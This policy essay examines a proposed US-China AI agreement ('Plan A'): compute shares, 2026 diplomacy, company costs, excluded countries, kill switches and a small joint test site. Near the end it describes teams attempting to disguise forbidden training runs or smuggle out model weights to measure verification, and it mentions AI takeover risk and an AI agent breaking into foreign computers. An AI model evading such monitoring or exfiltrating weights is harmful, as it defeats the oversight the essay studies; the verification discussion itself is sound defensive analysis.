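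*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that China will see itself as the loser. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The lead might shrink, or eight months might not be enough to dominate anyone. Even if it were enough, Chinese leaders might not realise this in time to want a deal.

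One of the planners replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want an agreement but the United States would have more. That makes an agreement more likely only if American confidence falls as Chinese confidence rises. If both governments expect to win, both will refuse unless they fear the race itself.

Friedman argues that access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier would attract China to Plan A, but are also the terms most likely to make it fail in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

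Leading states have accepted limits before when the terms favoured them. In 1921 the United States had the world's largest battleship programme under construction, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The US Secretary of State offered to scrap 30 ships, and the resulting 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five tons allowed to the United States. Japan resented the ratio and announced in 1934 that it would leave. An unequal split may persuade a state that is behind to join an agreement, but not to stay once it is stronger.

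### The balance of chips if the agreement fails

A leader also has to consider where it would stand after a collapse. Forethought gives these shares of the world's compute under Plan A:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the agreement** | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| **During the agreement, in 2040** | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |
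| **After mutual destruction** | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |

The first and last rows match because only the chips in cold storage would survive.

If the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would start the race from the position shown in the middle row. Destruction would restore the American lead in chips, but China would keep what it had learned, probably including new chip technology. Forethought thinks China could plausibly become dominant in either case because of its industrial strength, and that this would probably lead to a single global dictator. It still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of this outcome, but would like a version that stays closer to the present balance.

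A Chinese strategist could make the opposite complaint, that after ten years of building an economy on 20% of the world's compute, China would be left with a small stock of old chips and a tenth of what the United States had.

The last row also depends on what happens to other countries' data centres. By Forethought's rounded figures, the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. If the United States and China destroyed only each other's data centres, the rest of the world's 45% share would be roughly 5,000 times as large as everything the two powers had in storage. Neither would be likely to accept that, so the row assumes that third countries lose their new data centres too, even if they had no part in the dispute.

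How much a leading state risks depends on what it shares. If a joint facility closes in an orderly way, the chips can go back to their owners, but the engineers will still know what they learned. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would therefore be much riskier for the United States than a facility that only blocked large training runs and let each country keep its research secret. The more limited facility would also offer China less.

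### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

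Trump ruled out anything closer within days. On 26 September he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he rejected a joint venture, saying it would give away American secrets (MyJoyOnline, *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*). The same day he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI either, because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

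The objection about secrets applies mainly to joint research, since a facility that ran only older models would reveal much less. But Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so he has rejected restraint as well as sharing.

China's public statements are more favorable to cooperation, but they concern safety and access rather than shared laboratories. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. VOA reports that days earlier a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. In neither statement did China offer to share its own chips or unpublished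 methods.

The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The most specific outcome was the understanding on human involvement in military operations, but neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

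US chip policy was moving in the opposite direction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. A Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying that remote access "has been curtailed". A government that objects to Chinese companies renting its chips remotely is far from giving Chinese engineers physical access to a shared facility.

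The incident channel would let one government tell the other that something had gone wrong, for example that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country. It would not be a first version of joint control, because each side would keep its own chips and could choose not to report an incident. No government appears to have proposed joint compute, and experts who spoke to VOA expected the two countries to discuss notification rather than technological cooperation.

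Even notification takes some work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He observes that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that belief made a deal impossible in the example above.

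The American position could change, however. MyJoyOnline cites a Politico poll from late September in which two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% of the Trump supporters polled would have preferred a pause. A future president who shared that view could change American policy even if the balance of chips stayed the same.

### The companies that own the chips

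The US government can't pool American compute without dealing with the companies that own it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Together, the four American companies planned to spend about 37 times as much per year as Alibaba.

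Buying the hardware would be expensive but possible. A fifth of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, at roughly $30,000 each, would cost a joint facility about $120 billion before buildings and power. That is less than a fifth of what those four companies planned to spend in 2026. The companies' bigger loss would be the business they had expected to do with the chips. A cloud provider that sold its newest hardware to the facility would also need an immediate replacement to offer its customers.

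Plan A avoids this by letting firms such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models in monitored data centres, but it would require them to publish their research. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR staff member, supports the idea in principle but says it would be very hard to achieve. It argues that the policy would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The post predicts a more limited system in which outside auditors examine the companies' work.

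Some companies would lose more than others. Chipmakers would suffer most from a cap on new hardware, but a joint facility that kept expanding could become their biggest customer. A developer might welcome a limit that also held back all its competitors, and Al Jazeera reports that the heads of some of the largest American technology firms agreed in September on the need to slow down. But companies that favour a slower pace may not favour parity with China. Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls and action against distillation, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also expects such a lead to help its efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. The lead may well make China more willing to talk, but it would also let the United States demand more in return for sharing anything.

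### Two powers and everyone else

An agreement that stops the United States and China from dominating each other could help them dominate everyone else. Under Plan A, other countries would eventually join as observers with almost no voting power. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to AI models and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country could do much with AI by itself.

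That seems too dismissive, given that other countries make essential chipmaking equipment and would have 45% of the world's compute by 2040. They are already joining groups led by one power or the other. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). In November, nine others, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Many of these governments would be alarmed if their patron made a private deal with its rival.

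Countries that feel shut out of a great-power agreement may refuse to follow it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China saw the treaty as a way for those three to protect their position, and refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb the next year and kept testing above ground until 1980. The states running a joint AI facility could respond to such holdouts by controlling the supply of chips, but that would confirm the holdouts' suspicion that the facility was meant to hold them back.

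A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more generally that for any plan that limits AI while protecting outsiders, a similar plan without the protections would be better for the governments in charge. Those governments can negotiate with each other and leave everyone else out.

Privacy is one protection they might drop. The critique says Plan A would route nearly all use of AI through data centres where governments could read the traffic. By its account, the plan would let only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide run with firm guarantees that nobody will keep a user's data, one for every million that could run without them. If Washington cheated Beijing, Beijing could destroy its data centres, but an ordinary user whose government broke its promise could make no comparable threat.

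The planner who replied said that Plan A would still work with much more private computing. The planner also argued that the alternatives were worse, because Plan A would give more companies in more countries a frontier model and let the public see how developers train these models. This is a reasonable argument for preferring Plan A to a future in which one company or government wins outright. It answers the commenter's point less well, since the same two governments could later end the openness too.

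Putting the chips in one place also creates practical dangers. If the facility ran most of the world's AI, a flaw in its locks could shut down hospitals and banks in countries that had no say in its design. A small group that took over its management could control far more computing power than any company has today.

Two of the proposals compared earlier guard against this by giving members ways to shut down the chips. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the founders' kill switches should help keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. In the IOCCR, members could use their kill switches against the organisation itself if someone took control of it.

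These kill switches are a strong protection against misuse of the facility, provided that they work and that the states holding them aren't all on the same side. They do much less to prevent exclusion. A member can stop the others from using the chips against it, but it can't use its switch to make them share a medicine or sell it computing time at a fair price. A country outside the organisation has no switch. Members could give outsiders some protection by reserving a switch for a state that the non-members elect, and by putting that state's copy of the control equipment on its own territory.

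### A test site too small to fight over

The two governments could try some of these controls long before agreeing to pool frontier compute. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA. A jointly run test site would go further, though neither government is known to have suggested one.

The facility could be very small. Sixty-four chips would draw about 80 kilowatts and take about 15 months to reach even MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so seizing them would be pointless. The site could use Nvidia's H200, which China can already buy under licence, and run a model that anyone can download. Trump's objection about giving away secrets would then have little force, although the engineers would still learn something about each other's inspection methods.

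American and Chinese teams would take turns trying to cheat. One team might disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one or smuggle out a copy of the weights, while the other tried to catch it. Catching all of 20 independent attempts would be evidence, at 95% confidence, of a detection rate above 86%. Showing a rate above 95%, which the earlier example required when the prize for racing alone was 40 points, would take catching 59 in a row. A state would probably save its best trick for a real breach, so the results would overstate the defenders' ability. But any attempt that succeeded would reveal a weakness before the stakes were high.

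Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify the treaty, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

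The two sides could use the 1988 experiment to settle their argument over measurement because they had agreed on a limit in 1974. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI training, so they could use a test site to learn how well they can check a rule before deciding what the rule should be.
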